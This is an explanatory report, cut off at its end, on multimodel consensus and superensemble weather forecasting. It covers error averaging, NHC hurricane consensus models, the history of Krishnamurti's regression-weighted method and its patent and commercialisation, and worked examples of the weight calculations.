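# Superensemble and Multimodel Consensus Forecasting: Krishnamurti's Method, Its Evidence and Its Successors

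## Weather models, their errors and why averaging helps

A superensemble is a weather forecast that combines the forecasts of several computer models, correcting and weighting each model according to its past errors. The meteorologist T. N. Krishnamurti and his group at Florida State University introduced the method in 1999 and applied it to global weather, seasonal climate and hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, has run a similar method since 2015. Both are types of consensus, a forecast that combines the forecasts of several models, called its members. The simplest consensus is the plain average of the members. It needs no record of past errors, so a superensemble is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than that average, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

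### Two sources of error

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at each point of a three-dimensional grid. It solves the equations of motion to calculate these values a short time later, then repeats the process from the new values until it reaches the end of the forecast. The US Global Forecast System (GFS) has grid points about 13 kilometres apart on 64 levels, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, last updated in June 2026.

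Such a forecast can go wrong because the starting state is wrong. Observations are sparse over the oceans, where hurricanes spend most of their lives, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small initial error grows roughly exponentially. The forecast can also go wrong because the model is wrong. For example, a 13-kilometre grid is too coarse to represent a single thundercloud, so the model approximates clouds with formulas. These two sources of error are hard to separate. Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* that the model error of one time step is the starting error of the next, and chaos amplifies it in the same way. Bach and Ghil (2022) add in *A multi-model ensemble Kalman filter for data assimilation and forecasting* that treating the total error as the sum of the two becomes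 less justified at longer lead times (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it is for), because the two become correlated.

Forecasters use two kinds of ensemble against these errors. In a single-model ensemble, a weather centre runs one model many times from slightly different starting states to sample the uncertainty in the starting state. The GFS ensemble, for example, has 31 members. Some centres also vary the approximate formulas at random, but the runs still share most of their equations, so a flaw in those equations affects every run and the mean. A multimodel ensemble combines models built at different centres, so the equations vary as well. This report deals with consensus forecasts of the multimodel kind, in which the mean of a single-model ensemble can serve as one member.

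Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A model's bias is its average error over many past forecasts. *Ensemble or Consensus Models*, an educational page from Hurricanes: Science and Society, gives the example of a model whose storm tracks consistently fall too far to the left. A forecaster who knows the bias can subtract it from the next forecast. The remaining error, called random error, changes from case to case, so it can't be removed this way.

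Correcting a bias requires estimating it, and the estimate can change from season to season. For the 2025 Atlantic season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that NHC's official five-day positions fell on average 120 nautical miles to the east-northeast of the storm, with an average miss of 162 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). Over the previous five seasons, the corresponding bias was 11 nautical miles, so a correction based on those seasons would have removed almost none of the 2025 bias. But the 2025 figure rests on 64 forecasts from a few storms, so much of it may be due to chance.

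### What averaging does to an error

The error of member *i* can be written as a bias plus a random part, so the error of the average is the average bias plus the average random part. Biases in opposite directions cancel, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share.

For the random part, suppose there are *n* unbiased members, that each has error variance *s*², and that the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n* variances, *ns*², plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*² each. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides its variance by *n*², which leaves

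variance of the mean's error = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If five members each have a root-mean-square error of 100 nautical miles in one coordinate, such as east-west position, and their errors are independent (*r* = 0), the error of their mean is 100/√5, or about 45 miles. If *r* = 0.5, it is about 77 miles. With ten members, the error falls to 32 miles if *r* = 0 but only to 74 if *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.5, adding more members cannot reduce it below about 71 miles, because the variance approaches *rs*² as *n* grows. Once a consensus has a few members, adding a model with different errors helps more than adding another similar one.

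Averaging does not remove a bias that all the members share. If the five independent members also had a shared eastward bias of 50 miles, the root-mean-square error of their mean would rise from 45 miles to √(50² + 45²), or about 67 miles.

Even without these assumptions, the squared error of the mean in every forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus their average squared distance from the mean. The mean's squared error can therefore never exceed the members' average squared error. The mean can still do worse than the best member, and whether it beats that member over a season has to be checked against data.

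Estevez Moya and colleagues studied why the errors of different models fall on opposite sides of the truth, using systems far simpler than the atmosphere. They trained many small neural networks on the same chaotic series and had each one forecast several steps ahead. The networks shared one design and differed only in their random wiring. Their errors lay along the direction in which the chaos stretches small differences, on both sides of the true value, so averaging cancelled much of them. The error of the mean still grew at the rate set by the chaos, but it started smaller. If the errors had been independent, averaging *n* networks would have cut the error to 1/√*n* of its size. The actual reduction was smaller, which Estevez Moya and colleagues attribute to a few very bad networks.

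Real weather models also fall short because they are not independent. In the National Hurricane Center's list, the regional hurricane models HWRF and HMON and a version of the US Navy's COAMPS-TC all take their starting and boundary conditions from the GFS, so an error in the GFS can enter all three.

### How NHC scores a forecast

Every six hours during a cyclone's life, NHC forecasts the position of its centre and its intensity (maximum one-minute surface wind) for times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, NHC's specialists review the evidence and produce the best track, a smoothed estimate of the storm's position and intensity. Track error is the great-circle distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind, in knots.

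Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so a raw error says little about how good a forecast was. Skill puts it on a scale by comparing it with the error of a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For track forecasts, the baseline is CLIPER5, a regression model whose name stands for climatology and persistence. Its inputs are the storm's position and intensity, their recent changes, and the day of the year (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022, *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite*). It uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the average 48-hour track error was 53.4 nautical miles for the official forecast and 190.6 for CLIPER5, so the official forecast's skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4)/190.6, or 72 percent.

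The baseline for intensity is Decay-SHIFOR5. It starts with a similar regression forecast of wind, which assumes that the storm stays over water, and then weakens the storm wherever the CLIPER5 track crosses land. The 2025 Atlantic season shows why a baseline is useful. The official 48-hour intensity error was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 over the previous five years, because the storms were harder to forecast. The Decay-SHIFOR5 error rose from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, so the skill of the official forecasts relative to this baseline went up slightly, from 39 to 41 percent.

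These baselines measure difficulty only roughly. From 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5 errors explained 67 percent of the year-to-year variance in NHC's 24-hour track errors but only 23 percent at 120 hours, and Cangialosi and colleagues caution that the baselines are probably less useful for a single storm than for a season. Comparing skill across papers can also mislead, because CLIPER5 is more accurate when run afterwards on best-track data than it was with the rougher estimates available at the time. The same forecast therefore has less skill when measured against the best-track version.

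To compare models, forecasters use a homogeneous comparison, which scores every model on the same cases. Otherwise, a model whose forecasts were missing for the difficult storms would look better than it is.

### Early, late and interpolated models

A consensus can only use forecasts that are available when the forecaster needs them. In NHC's example, the official forecast for the cycle that begins at 12 UTC goes out at 15 UTC, but the GFS run that starts from 12 UTC data is not complete until about 16 UTC. Models that finish in time are called early models. The GFS is a late model, as are most of the elaborate models, which take hours to run on a supercomputer.

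To get around this, NHC starts from the previous GFS run, from 06 UTC. That run's six-hour forecast is for 12 UTC, and NHC now knows the storm's actual position and intensity at that time. A program smooths the old forecast and adjusts it so that its 12 UTC position and intensity match the observed ones. If the old run put the storm 20 miles too far north at 12 UTC, the later positions move south too. The result is an early version of the model, which forecasters call an interpolated model for historical reasons. NHC marks most of these with a final I, such as GFSI for the GFS and EMXI for the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The procedure works with runs up to 12 hours old.

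A hurricane consensus is usually an average of forecasts that are six or twelve hours old, all shifted to start from the storm's observed position. This probably makes their errors more correlated at short lead times, because any error in that position enters every forecast.

### The equal-weight consensus

Meteorologists knew that combining forecasts helped long before hurricane centres relied on it. *A History of Western North Pacific Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill* (Goerss, Sampson and Gross, 2004) traces the idea to work by Sanders in 1973 and Thompson in 1977, and its use for cyclone tracks to Leslie and Fraedrich in 1990. James Goerss of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed in *Tropical cyclone track forecasts using an ensemble of dynamical models* (2000) that a plain average of operational models was enough.

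Goerss averaged the forecasts of three models for the Atlantic seasons of 1995 and 1996: the US regional hurricane model GFDL, the US Navy's global model NOGAPS, and the UK Meteorological Office's global model. *Tropical Cyclone Forecasting Using an Ensemble of Dynamic Models*, a conference abstract of the work, gives the averaged forecast's errors as 65, 105 and 144 nautical miles at 24, 48 and 72 hours. These were 16, 20 and 23 percent below the errors of the best single model. The 95th percentile of error, a measure of the largest misses, also fell by 14 to 23 percent.

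Goerss had argued that averaging should help because of the "relative independence" of the models' forecasts. Averaging three equally good models with fully independent errors would have reduced the error by 42 percent. The actual reductions were smaller. Under the formula above, and treating the three models as equally good, they imply error correlations of roughly 0.56 at 24 hours and 0.39 at 72. This calculation is crude because it uses average distances instead of variances, but it puts hurricane models much nearer to the *r* = 0.5 case than to independence.

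NHC took up the idea quickly. According to *Hurricane Forecasts Using a Suite of Large-Scale Models* (2011), it introduced GUNS, the average of Goerss's three models, in 2000, then GUNA, which added the GFS, in 2001. Goerss, in *Quantifying Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Uncertainty*, compared GUNA with its four members over the Atlantic seasons of 2001 to 2003, in a homogeneous sample:

| Lead time | Four members, best to worst (n mi) | GUNA (n mi) | GUNA's gain over the best member |
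|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 68–81 | 61 | 10% |
| 48 h | 122–145 | 112 | 8% |
| 72 h | 186–216 | 165 | 11% |
| 96 h | 241–306 | 214 | 11% |
| 120 h | 312–385 | 271 | 13% |

The average beat every member at every lead time, though its margin over the best member was smaller than in 1995–96. If a member in the middle of each range is taken as typical, the implied correlation is again about 0.5 to 0.6.

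GUNA could be computed only when all four models had arrived, which was 72 percent of the time at 24 hours and 50 percent at 120. Goerss therefore tested a looser rule, CONU, which averaged whatever was available from a pool of five models as long as there were at least two. Its errors were about the same as GUNA's on the same cases, and it was available 91 percent of the time at 24 hours and 85 percent at 120. NHC began to run it in 2004. On the additional cases that CONU could cover, average errors rose for both CONU and the official forecast, partly because fewer models tend to be available for weak storms, which are harder to forecast. Homogeneous comparison keeps such differences in difficulty from skewing the results.

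Goerss and colleagues measured how the error of consensus forecasts in the western North Pacific changed as models were added. In 2002 the 72-hour error was 357 kilometres for a consensus from a pool of two models, 342 from five, 329 from seven and 309 from eight. The formula with *r* = 0.5 gives the same overall reduction from two members to eight, about 13 percent, but it puts most of that reduction between two and five, where the actual error fell by only 4 percent. The pools were not always complete, and a new model can be better or worse than the ones already there. Availability rose from 84 to 97 percent, which Goerss and colleagues thought might be just as valuable to a forecaster as the lower error.

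An equal-weight average gives a very bad forecast as much weight as the others. For Hurricane Kate in 2003, one five-day consensus forecast included a UK Meteorological Office track that ended more than 1,000 nautical miles from the consensus position. If all four models were in that average, the outlier moved it more than 330 nautical miles from the average of the other three. The consensus missed by about 600 nautical miles. Disagreement among the members did give some warning of such errors. Over the three seasons, the distance of the members from their mean had a correlation of 0.63 with the error of the consensus at 96 hours.

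NHC's present track consensus, TVCN (called TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the eastern Pacific), and its intensity counterpart, IVCN, still use CONU's rule. Each averages whatever is available from a fixed pool, with a minimum of two members. NHC reviews the pools before each season, and their membership has changed. An earlier National Weather Service list has six possible members for TVCA, of which only the ECMWF and UK models remain on the June 2026 list. The additions include the mean of the GFS ensemble and GDMI, NHC's label for the mean of Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, adjusted so that it is available in time. Even this consensus therefore involves a judgement about which models are good, since leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero.

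### Weights from past performance

When some members are more accurate than others, an equally weighted average can be worse than the best member alone. Suppose one forecast has a root-mean-square error of 100 miles and another 300, both unbiased and with independent errors. Their plain average has an error of 158 miles. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, inversely proportional to the error variances, reduce the error to 95 miles.

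The classic source for this idea is from outside meteorology. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to set the weights. They tried several ways of calculating the weights and concluded that the combined forecast can have a lower mean-square error than either original. A superensemble extends this principle to many models and uses multiple regression to set the weights.

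How much optimal weights can improve on a plain average depends on how unequal the members' errors are. In the example above the errors differ by a factor of three, but those of GUNA's best and worst members at 72 hours differed by a factor of only 1.16. If two forecasts have errors of 186 and 216 miles and a correlation of 0.5, the plain average has an error of about 174 miles, and the best possible weights, roughly 0.65 and 0.35, reduce it to about 172. Finding those weights requires knowing the error variances and the correlation exactly, and a forecaster has to estimate them from a few seasons of storms. Economists have met the same difficulty. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that in practice the simple average has often outperformed Bates and Granger's optimal weights. The usual explanation is estimation error, which, as Elliott observes,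 can only be right if the gain from the optimal weights is small.

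## How the method arose at Florida State University

Fitted weights are useful only if they stay roughly right after the period used to estimate them. In the late 1990s, experiments with a model far simpler than the atmosphere gave Krishnamurti's group reason to think they would.

By then Krishnamurti had worked on tropical weather for almost forty years. He studied physics in Delhi, where he lived near the India Meteorological Department and became interested in meteorology while visiting a library there. In their obituary, *Tiruvalam Natarajan Krishnamurti (1932–2018)*, Rajeevan and Srinivasan (2018) write that he chose the University of Chicago for his doctorate because so many leading meteorologists worked there. His adviser was Herbert Riehl, a pioneer of hurricane research, and his thesis mapped the subtropical jet stream in winter. After some years in Los Angeles he moved to Florida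 State. Rajeevan and Srinivasan date the move to 1965, but a *Tallahassee Democrat* article that All Things FSU reposted as *Father of Modern Tropical Meterology* (2018) dates it to 1967.

At Florida State, Krishnamurti developed a regional model that the India Meteorological Department used for many years, and he showed that including observed rainfall in a model's starting state improves short-range forecasts. He also worked on global spectral models, which represent each weather field as a sum of waves instead of as values on a grid. His group's global spectral model, started from satellite estimates of rainfall, later supplied several members of the superensemble.

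### An experiment with a very small model

A low-order spectral model represents a flow with only a few waves, so a handful of numbers describes it. The group's version goes back to Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 reduced convection in a heated layer of fluid to three equations. One variable measures how strongly the fluid overturns, and the other two describe its temperature pattern. The solutions are chaotic, as the atmosphere is, but thousands of forecasts take very little computing.

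Krishnamurti, Rajendran and colleagues turned this one model into many by altering the forcing terms in its equations, as they explain in *Improved Skill for the Anomaly Correlation of Geopotential Heights at 500 hPa* (2003). The alterations stood in for the different formulas that real models use for cumulus clouds. Each altered version served as a separate forecast model, and a further run, the "nature run", represented the real weather.

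In *Multimodel Ensemble Forecasts for Weather and Seasonal Climate* (2000), Krishnamurti, Kishtawal and colleagues divided 200 time units of this artificial weather into 70 for training and 130 for forecasting. They used multiple regression on the first 70 to find the weights that brought the combined forecasts closest to the nature run. They then applied those weights to the next 130, where the combination outperformed every individual model. Only the forecast phase tested the method. During training, the combination's squared error could not exceed the best model's, because the regression could have given that model a weight of one and the others zero.

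The group also found that the weights changed very little over time, and considered this stability a key element of the method's success. Chaos makes a system's state hard to predict, but it need not change how a flawed model typically relates to the truth. The experiment was a favourable case, however, because the equations for the models and for "nature" stayed the same between training and forecasting. Weather centres regularly upgrade their models, and an upgrade can make old weights wrong.

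### The first papers

The method appeared in *Science* on 3 September 1999. In *Improved weather and seasonal climate forecasts from multimodel superensemble*, Krishnamurti, Kishtawal and colleagues (1999) reported that it outperformed all the individual models in medium-range weather, multiseasonal and hurricane forecasts, and had higher skill than plain ensemble averaging. The 21-page *Journal of Climate* paper of 2000 described the low-order experiment and the three applications, and reported major gains over the best models "in many instances". Its seasonal tests used atmospheric models with prescribed sea temperatures and sea ice, which made them easier than a real seasonal forecast, where the ocean must be predicted too.

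Some accounts, including the *Democrat* article and Wright's radio report, *FSU Superensemble May Save Us This Summer*, date the superensemble to 1998. *Superensemble Forecasts for Weather and Climate*, by Krishnamurti, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, gives 1999 as the year they first developed the method, but it also shows global wind forecasts for August 1998, so the two dates are compatible.

Krishnamurti chose the name "superensemble" to stress that this ensemble had higher skill than its members and than their bias-removed mean, which is the equal-weight average of the members after subtracting each one's bias. The name doesn't mean an ensemble of ensembles.

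### What was new

Meteorologists had spent a quarter of a century thinking about how to combine forecasts. Harvey Stern, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, reviews this history in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process*. In 1973 Frederick Sanders studied daily temperature and rain forecasts made by people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that few if any regular forecasters beat the group's consensus. In 1977 Philip Thompson proposed replacing informal consensus with "an objective and quantitative method", which weighted two forecasts on the assumption that their errors were independent.

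The weak point was the assumption that the forecasts' errors were independent. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have root-mean-square errors of 100 and 200 miles. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination has an error of 89 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, those same weights give an error of 106 miles, which is larger than the error of the better forecast alone. The best weights are then 1 and 0. At still higher correlations the second weight becomes negative, because the poorer forecast is useful mainly for estimating the error that the two share.

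In 1980, nineteen years before the *Science* paper, Stern suggested accounting for the correlations by applying multiple linear regression to records of past forecasts. This is the central step of a superensemble. Yet Stern's experiments in the following years showed gains from simply averaging forecasts from different sources, and Clemen's 1989 review, *Combining forecasts*, also found that simple methods often work reasonably well.

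Correcting single models statistically was also established practice. Most weather services compared a month of a model's forecasts with the observed mean for that month to see whether the model ran too cold, warm, moist or dry. The US National Weather Service went further with model output statistics, regression equations that convert a model's output into forecasts of local weather. A superensemble with one member is a correction of this kind. It fits a line, *y* = *mx* + *n*, to past forecasts *x* and observations *y*. The constant *n* shifts the forecast, and the slope *m* strengthens or weakens its departures from normal.

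In one test of global wind forecasts, Krishnamurti and colleagues found that half of the superensemble's improvement in skill came from a single model, and they estimated that correcting one model could yield a gain of up to 20 percent. This is hard to reconcile with their 2000 paper, which "completely attributed" the improvements to the collective information of all the models. The finding also means that a comparison with uncorrected models exaggerates the value of the weights, because an equal-weight average of corrected models would share much of the gain. Krishnamurti and colleagues replied that a poor model remains poor after bias removal, so it still degrades an average that gives it the same weight as the best model.

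A constant bias doesn't by itself lower a model's weight, because the method subtracts the bias before applying the weights. Wright's report is therefore wrong to give the example of a centre that counts for less in the final forecast because it consistently predicts too little rain. A model gets a low weight if its departures from its own average are a poor guide to what happens, or if they mostly repeat information that other members already provide.

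The group mainly added scale to these older ideas. It took operational forecasts from weather centres around the world and ran a separate regression for each variable at each grid point and height, which produced some six or seven million coefficients. A model could therefore have more weight over Europe than over the tropics, or for wind than for rain. The group also applied the same procedure to daily weather, seasonal climate and hurricanes. The 1999 paper advanced application more than statistical theory, and its most contestable claim was that fitted weights beat equal ones.

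### Real-time global forecasts

The group soon ran the global version every day. In the early 2000s the group combined eleven forecasts and published the results on a website. Its maps covered pressure, wind, temperature and the height of the 500-hectopascal surface up to six days ahead, and rainfall up to five days ahead. The site also showed an experimental flood forecast and the system's recent errors.

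Krishnamurti and colleagues list the eleven members as the operational models of the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the US Navy, plus several versions of Florida State's own model. The Florida State versions differed in the formula that converted satellite measurements into rain rates, which the group used to adjust the model's starting state. These versions could sample uncertainty about tropical rain, but they shared the model's other flaws, so they probably added less than the same number of outside models would have. Krishnamurti and Mishra's *Global NWP Superensemble from multimodels* describes a later version that used seven models, including that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

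This was a university experiment, but two scientists from the Environmental Modeling Center, which develops the US government's weather models, helped write the 2003 paper on 500-hectopascal forecasts.

### The patent

Krishnamurti filed a provisional patent application for the method on 10 November 1999, about ten weeks after the *Science* paper, and a full application a year later. The US patent office granted patent 6,535,817, *Methods, systems and computer program products for generating weather forecasts* (Krishnamurti 2003), on 18 March 2003. Krishnamurti was the sole inventor, and Florida State's research foundation owned the patent.

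The patent has 29 claims. The first covers a method with four steps: collecting past forecasts from several weather models, collecting observations for the same period, comparing the two to determine how each model performed, and generating a "multi-model superensemble" based on that performance. Later claims cover combining weights with new forecasts, and a computer system and software for carrying out the method. The possible observations include rainfall, temperature, wind, pressure, and the positions and intensities of tropical cyclones.

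Least squares appears only in narrower, dependent claims. Read literally, the first claim would cover almost any method of combining weather models that uses their past performance, including much of what Stern had proposed in 1980. A court might not have upheld so broad a reading. US patents of this period normally last 20 years from the full application, so this one would have run until November 2020.

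### From the university to a private supplier

The hurricane version, the Florida State Superensemble (FSSE), took longer to become a routine product. The group made real-time test forecasts in 1999, including some for Hurricane Floyd. According to the *Democrat*, Krishnamurti began offering forecasts to NHC in 2000. The group's paper *Hurricane Forecasts Using a Suite of Large-Scale Models* describes the 2004 and 2005 seasons as the first in which NHC received the forecasts regularly and on time.

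A forecast usually took ten minutes to compute. The group made 323 forecasts in 2004 and 453 in 2005, compared with 434 and 588 for NHC's own interpolated forecast. It waited until a system had reached tropical-storm strength and made no forecast if three or more members were missing.

NHC's forecasters were free to disregard the result, and they did so for Hurricane Charley in August 2004. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported in *Predicting the next big one* that the superensemble repeatedly forecast a track farther south than NHC thought possible, and that Krishnamurti e-mailed these forecasts to the centre. NHC relied on other models, and Charley followed the path that the Florida State group had predicted three days earlier. This success brought the method public attention, although a single case is little evidence of general accuracy.

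In 2006 a private company, WeatherPredict Consulting, took over delivery of the forecasts. Florida State had signed a 20-year agreement with it in 2001, according to the *Democrat*, and kept the terms confidential. The university nevertheless continued to supply NHC. Joel Sivillo, a meteorologist at WeatherPredict, told the *Lakeland Ledger* in June 2006 that the company had allowed this because it was not yet ready to sell the forecasts itself. Forum users quoted the newspaper's report in a thread started by upupandaway, *article on FSU Superensemble and NHC from Lakeland Ledger*.

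The prospect that NHC might lose the forecasts caused a public dispute. A Tampa newspaper wrote in an editorial that the university had acted over the objections of NHC's director, Max Mayfield, and changed course only after bad publicity (reposted by Cookiely, 2006, in the forum thread *Superensemble*). The editorial dated the sale of the rights to 2006, but the *Democrat*'s date of 2001 is more likely, because Sivillo said the company had held the rights for some time. WeatherPredict supplied the forecasts to NHC that season, while Florida State ran its own version for research and did not send it to the centre.

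WeatherPredict was still the supplier in 2018. Its operational forecasting team included Eric Williford, who co-wrote the 1999 *Science* paper. NOAA, NHC's parent agency, has since said that RenaissanceRe Risk Sciences holds the exclusive commercial rights and provides forecasts to NHC in real time. The company is presumably WeatherPredict's successor or an affiliate. Their agreement also provides for joint research, including using AI to improve accuracy and extending the forecasts from five days to seven.

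Private ownership has limited what the public can see. In *Government hides its best hurricane predictions*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation criticised a 2020 agreement that required NOAA to treat forecasts using the company's technique as trade secrets until 2025. Researchers can read Florida State's papers on the version the university ran, but the FSSE forecasts that NHC has received since 2006 come from a proprietary system whose members and training data may differ.

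Krishnamurti retired in 2008 but continued to do research. Pasch and Beven (2012) point out in *Krish's Influence on the National Hurricane Center* that his influence on NHC went beyond the superensemble. Several of his graduate students worked there, including Richard Pasch, one of his doctoral students. In 2016 Krishnamurti and colleagues published a review of superensemble forecasting for weather, seasonal climate and hurricanes, which Bach and Ghil cite to support their view that multimodel forecasts have been "enormously successful". He died on 7 February 2018, aged 86.

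## The regression step by step: training, bias removal and weights

The method that Florida State published is simple enough to work through by hand for a single number. Take one variable at one grid point and one lead time, such as the temperature over Tallahassee two days ahead. During the training phase, the past period that supplies the biases and weights, a forecaster collects each member's daily forecasts and the temperatures that followed. In the forecast phase, the forecaster puts the members' new forecasts into the formula

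*S* = *Ō* + Σ *aᵢ*(*Fᵢ* − *F̄ᵢ*).

*S* is the superensemble forecast, and *Ō* is the average observed value over the training phase. For member *i*, *Fᵢ* is the new forecast, *F̄ᵢ* is the average forecast over the training phase, and *aᵢ* is the weight. Σ adds the terms for all *N* members. Each bracket holds a departure, the amount by which a member's new forecast is above or below its training average. If a member always runs 2 degrees too warm, its training average is also 2 degrees too warm, so the subtraction removes the bias.

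### From the training record to the weights

The weights are the values that minimize the total squared error over the training days,

*G* = Σₜ (*Sₜ* − *Oₜ*)²,

where *Oₜ* is the observed value on day *t* and *Sₜ* is what the formula would have given for that day. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. One error of 10 degrees adds as much to *G* as a hundred errors of 1 degree.

To find the minimum, write *fₖₜ* for the departure of member *k* on day *t*, and *oₜ* for the observed departure, *Oₜ* − *Ō*. The error on day *t* is then Σₖ *aₖfₖₜ* − *oₜ*. At the minimum, the derivative of *G* with respect to each weight *aⱼ* is zero:

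2 Σₜ *fⱼₜ*(Σₖ *aₖfₖₜ* − *oₜ*) = 0.

Rearranging gives one equation per member:

Σₖ *aₖRⱼₖ* = *bⱼ*, where *Rⱼₖ* = Σₜ *fⱼₜfₖₜ* and *bⱼ* = Σₜ *fⱼₜoₜ*.

Statisticians call these the normal equations. *Application of Multimodel Superensemble Technique on the TIGGE Suite of Operational Models* (2021), which applies the method to rainfall over India, gives them in the same form. The weights depend only on *Rⱼₖ* and *bⱼ*. When divided by the number of training days, *Rⱼₖ* is the covariance between members *j* and *k* (or the variance of one member, if *j* = *k*), and *bⱼ* is the covariance between member *j* and the observations.

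For two members, the solution for the first weight is

*a*₁ = (*b*₁*R*₂₂ − *b*₂*R*₁₂) / (*R*₁₁*R*₂₂ − *R*₁₂²),

and swapping the subscripts 1 and 2 gives the second. Suppose that the observed temperature and both members' forecasts have a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5°C). Member 1 has a covariance of 18 with the observations, member 2 has 14, and the two members have a covariance of 15 with each other. Then *a*₁ = (450 − 210)/400 = 0.6 and *a*₂ = (350 − 270)/400 = 0.2.

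Used alone, member 1 would have a weight of 18/25 = 0.72 and member 2 a weight of 14/25 = 0.56. When the two are combined, member 2's weight falls by nearly two thirds, although it is only moderately worse than member 1, because member 1 already contains much of its useful information. If their covariance were above 19.4, member 2's weight would be negative. If one member is an exact combination of others, the normal equations have no unique solution. Near-duplicate members make the weights unstable, which is why the group later solved the equations by singular value decomposition.

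### Three ways to combine the same forecasts

Suppose the average observed temperature during training was 20°C, while member 1 averaged 22 and member 2 averaged 19. Their biases are therefore +2 and −1. Today member 1 forecasts 25 and member 2 forecasts 21, so their departures are 3 and 2. With the weights just calculated, the three combinations are:

| Combination | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
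| Raw mean | (25 + 21) / 2 | 23.0°C |
| Bias-removed mean | 20 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 | 22.5°C |
| Superensemble | 20 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 | 22.2°C |

The bias-removed mean is a superensemble in which every weight is 1/*N*. Bias removal alone lowers the forecast from 23.0 to 22.5, and it needs only the averages. The weights then lower it to 22.2. They favour member 1 over member 2 by three to one, and they sum to 0.8 instead of 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which keep the same ratio but sum to 1, would raise the forecast to 22.75, which is 2.75 above the training average. Multiplying that difference by 0.8 gives 2.2, and so a forecast of 22.2.

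When the weights sum to less than one, they pull the forecast towards the training average, which corrects for the part of the models' departures that is wrong. In this example, on days when member 1 ran 5 degrees above its own average, the observed temperature was on average only 3.6 degrees above normal, so a forecast that used member 1's full departure would have been 1.4 degrees too warm on average. If the members' departures had no relation to the weather that followed, the weights would be zero and the superensemble would forecast *Ō* every day.

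With one member, the formula becomes

*S* = *aF* + (*Ō* − *aF̄*),

which is the straight-line correction that weather services already applied to single models. For member 1 alone, the line is *S* = 0.72*F* + 4.16, so a forecast of 25 becomes 22.2. The slope equals the correlation between forecasts and observations, multiplied by the ratio of the observed standard deviation to the forecast one. It can therefore exceed one if a model's forecasts vary too little. Krishnamurti's patent introduces the method with this one-model line and suggests using its slope as the model's weight. This would go wrong with several related members. The separate slopes of 0.72 and 0.56 sum to 1.28, and using both would count the shared information twice and give 23.3.

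The covariances in the example give a root-mean-square error over the training phase of 3.64°C for the raw mean, 3.61 for the bias-removed mean and 3.38 for the superensemble. Multiplying the bias-removed mean's departures by 0.8 lowers its error to 3.49, and member 1 alone has an error of 3.47 after its linear correction. About half of the superensemble's advantage over the bias-removed mean therefore comes from scaling the departures rather than from distinguishing good members from bad ones, and a comparison with the bias-removed mean alone can't separate the two effects.

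The superensemble's average error over the training phase is zero whatever the weights, because each member's departures from its training mean average to zero. The averages alone therefore remove the bias, although Krishnamurti and colleagues describe the effect of the regression as "collective bias removal". The weights determine how much each member's departure on a particular day changes the forecast.

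### Weights in two real forecasts

In the group's worked example, which covers rainfall from Typhoon Halong in July 2002, the weights add up to far more than one. Nine members forecast a day's rain, two to three days ahead, for a point on the western shore of Luzon in the Philippines. Their raw mean was 51.7 millimetres, their bias-removed mean was 61.9, and the superensemble forecast was 101.7. The satellite estimate was 110.4 millimetres.

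The nine weights sum to 1.82, so the formula nearly doubled the members' departures. The average departure was 35.7 millimetres above a training mean of 26.1. Multiplying that departure by 1.82, with the members weighted equally, and adding the training mean gives 91.4 millimetres, which accounts for about three quarters of the superensemble's increase over the bias-removed mean. The rest came from giving more weight to members that happened to forecast more rain, especially the Australian model, which had a weight of 0.60. The members' rainfall had evidently varied too little at this location during the preceding four months, so the regression amplified their departures.

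At a second point, in the South China Sea, the weights sum to 2.56. The superensemble forecast 94.6 millimetres there, which was above the observed 85.9 but far closer than the bias-removed mean of 42.9. The highest weight was for a Florida State run that forecast only 23 millimetres. Krishnamurti and colleagues warn that a high weight does not guarantee a good forecast in a particular case.

In their example of Typhoon Olga in 1999, five models forecast the storm's latitude three days ahead, and all of them put it too far south, between 21.5 and 24.6 degrees north. The superensemble forecast was 25.9 and the observed latitude was 26.4. The paper presents this as evidence that the models' past behaviour carries over to a new storm. But some of the weights were negative, and the five sum to −0.02, so a southward shift shared by all the models had almost no effect on the result. The average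 latitude of the earlier storms that year was 25.7, and using that as the forecast would also have beaten all five models. The case therefore gives little support to the weights. The group's later hurricane forecasts used changes in position instead of positions, which makes the training average a more sensible fallback.

Single cases like these can't show which combination is better. *A Comparison of Three Kinds of Multimodel Ensemble Forecast Techniques* (Zhi, Qi and colleagues, 2012) compared them using forecasts from four centres for the Northern Hemisphere in August 2007. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface one to five days ahead, the superensemble's error was 16 percent lower than the best single model's, and the bias-removed mean's was about 8 percent lower. At six and seven days, the two combinations had about the same error. Dropping the least accurate model improved the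 bias-removed mean but made almost no difference to the superensemble, which had already given that model a small weight. The final comparison covered only 15 days, too few to measure the superensemble's advantage precisely.

### The full system

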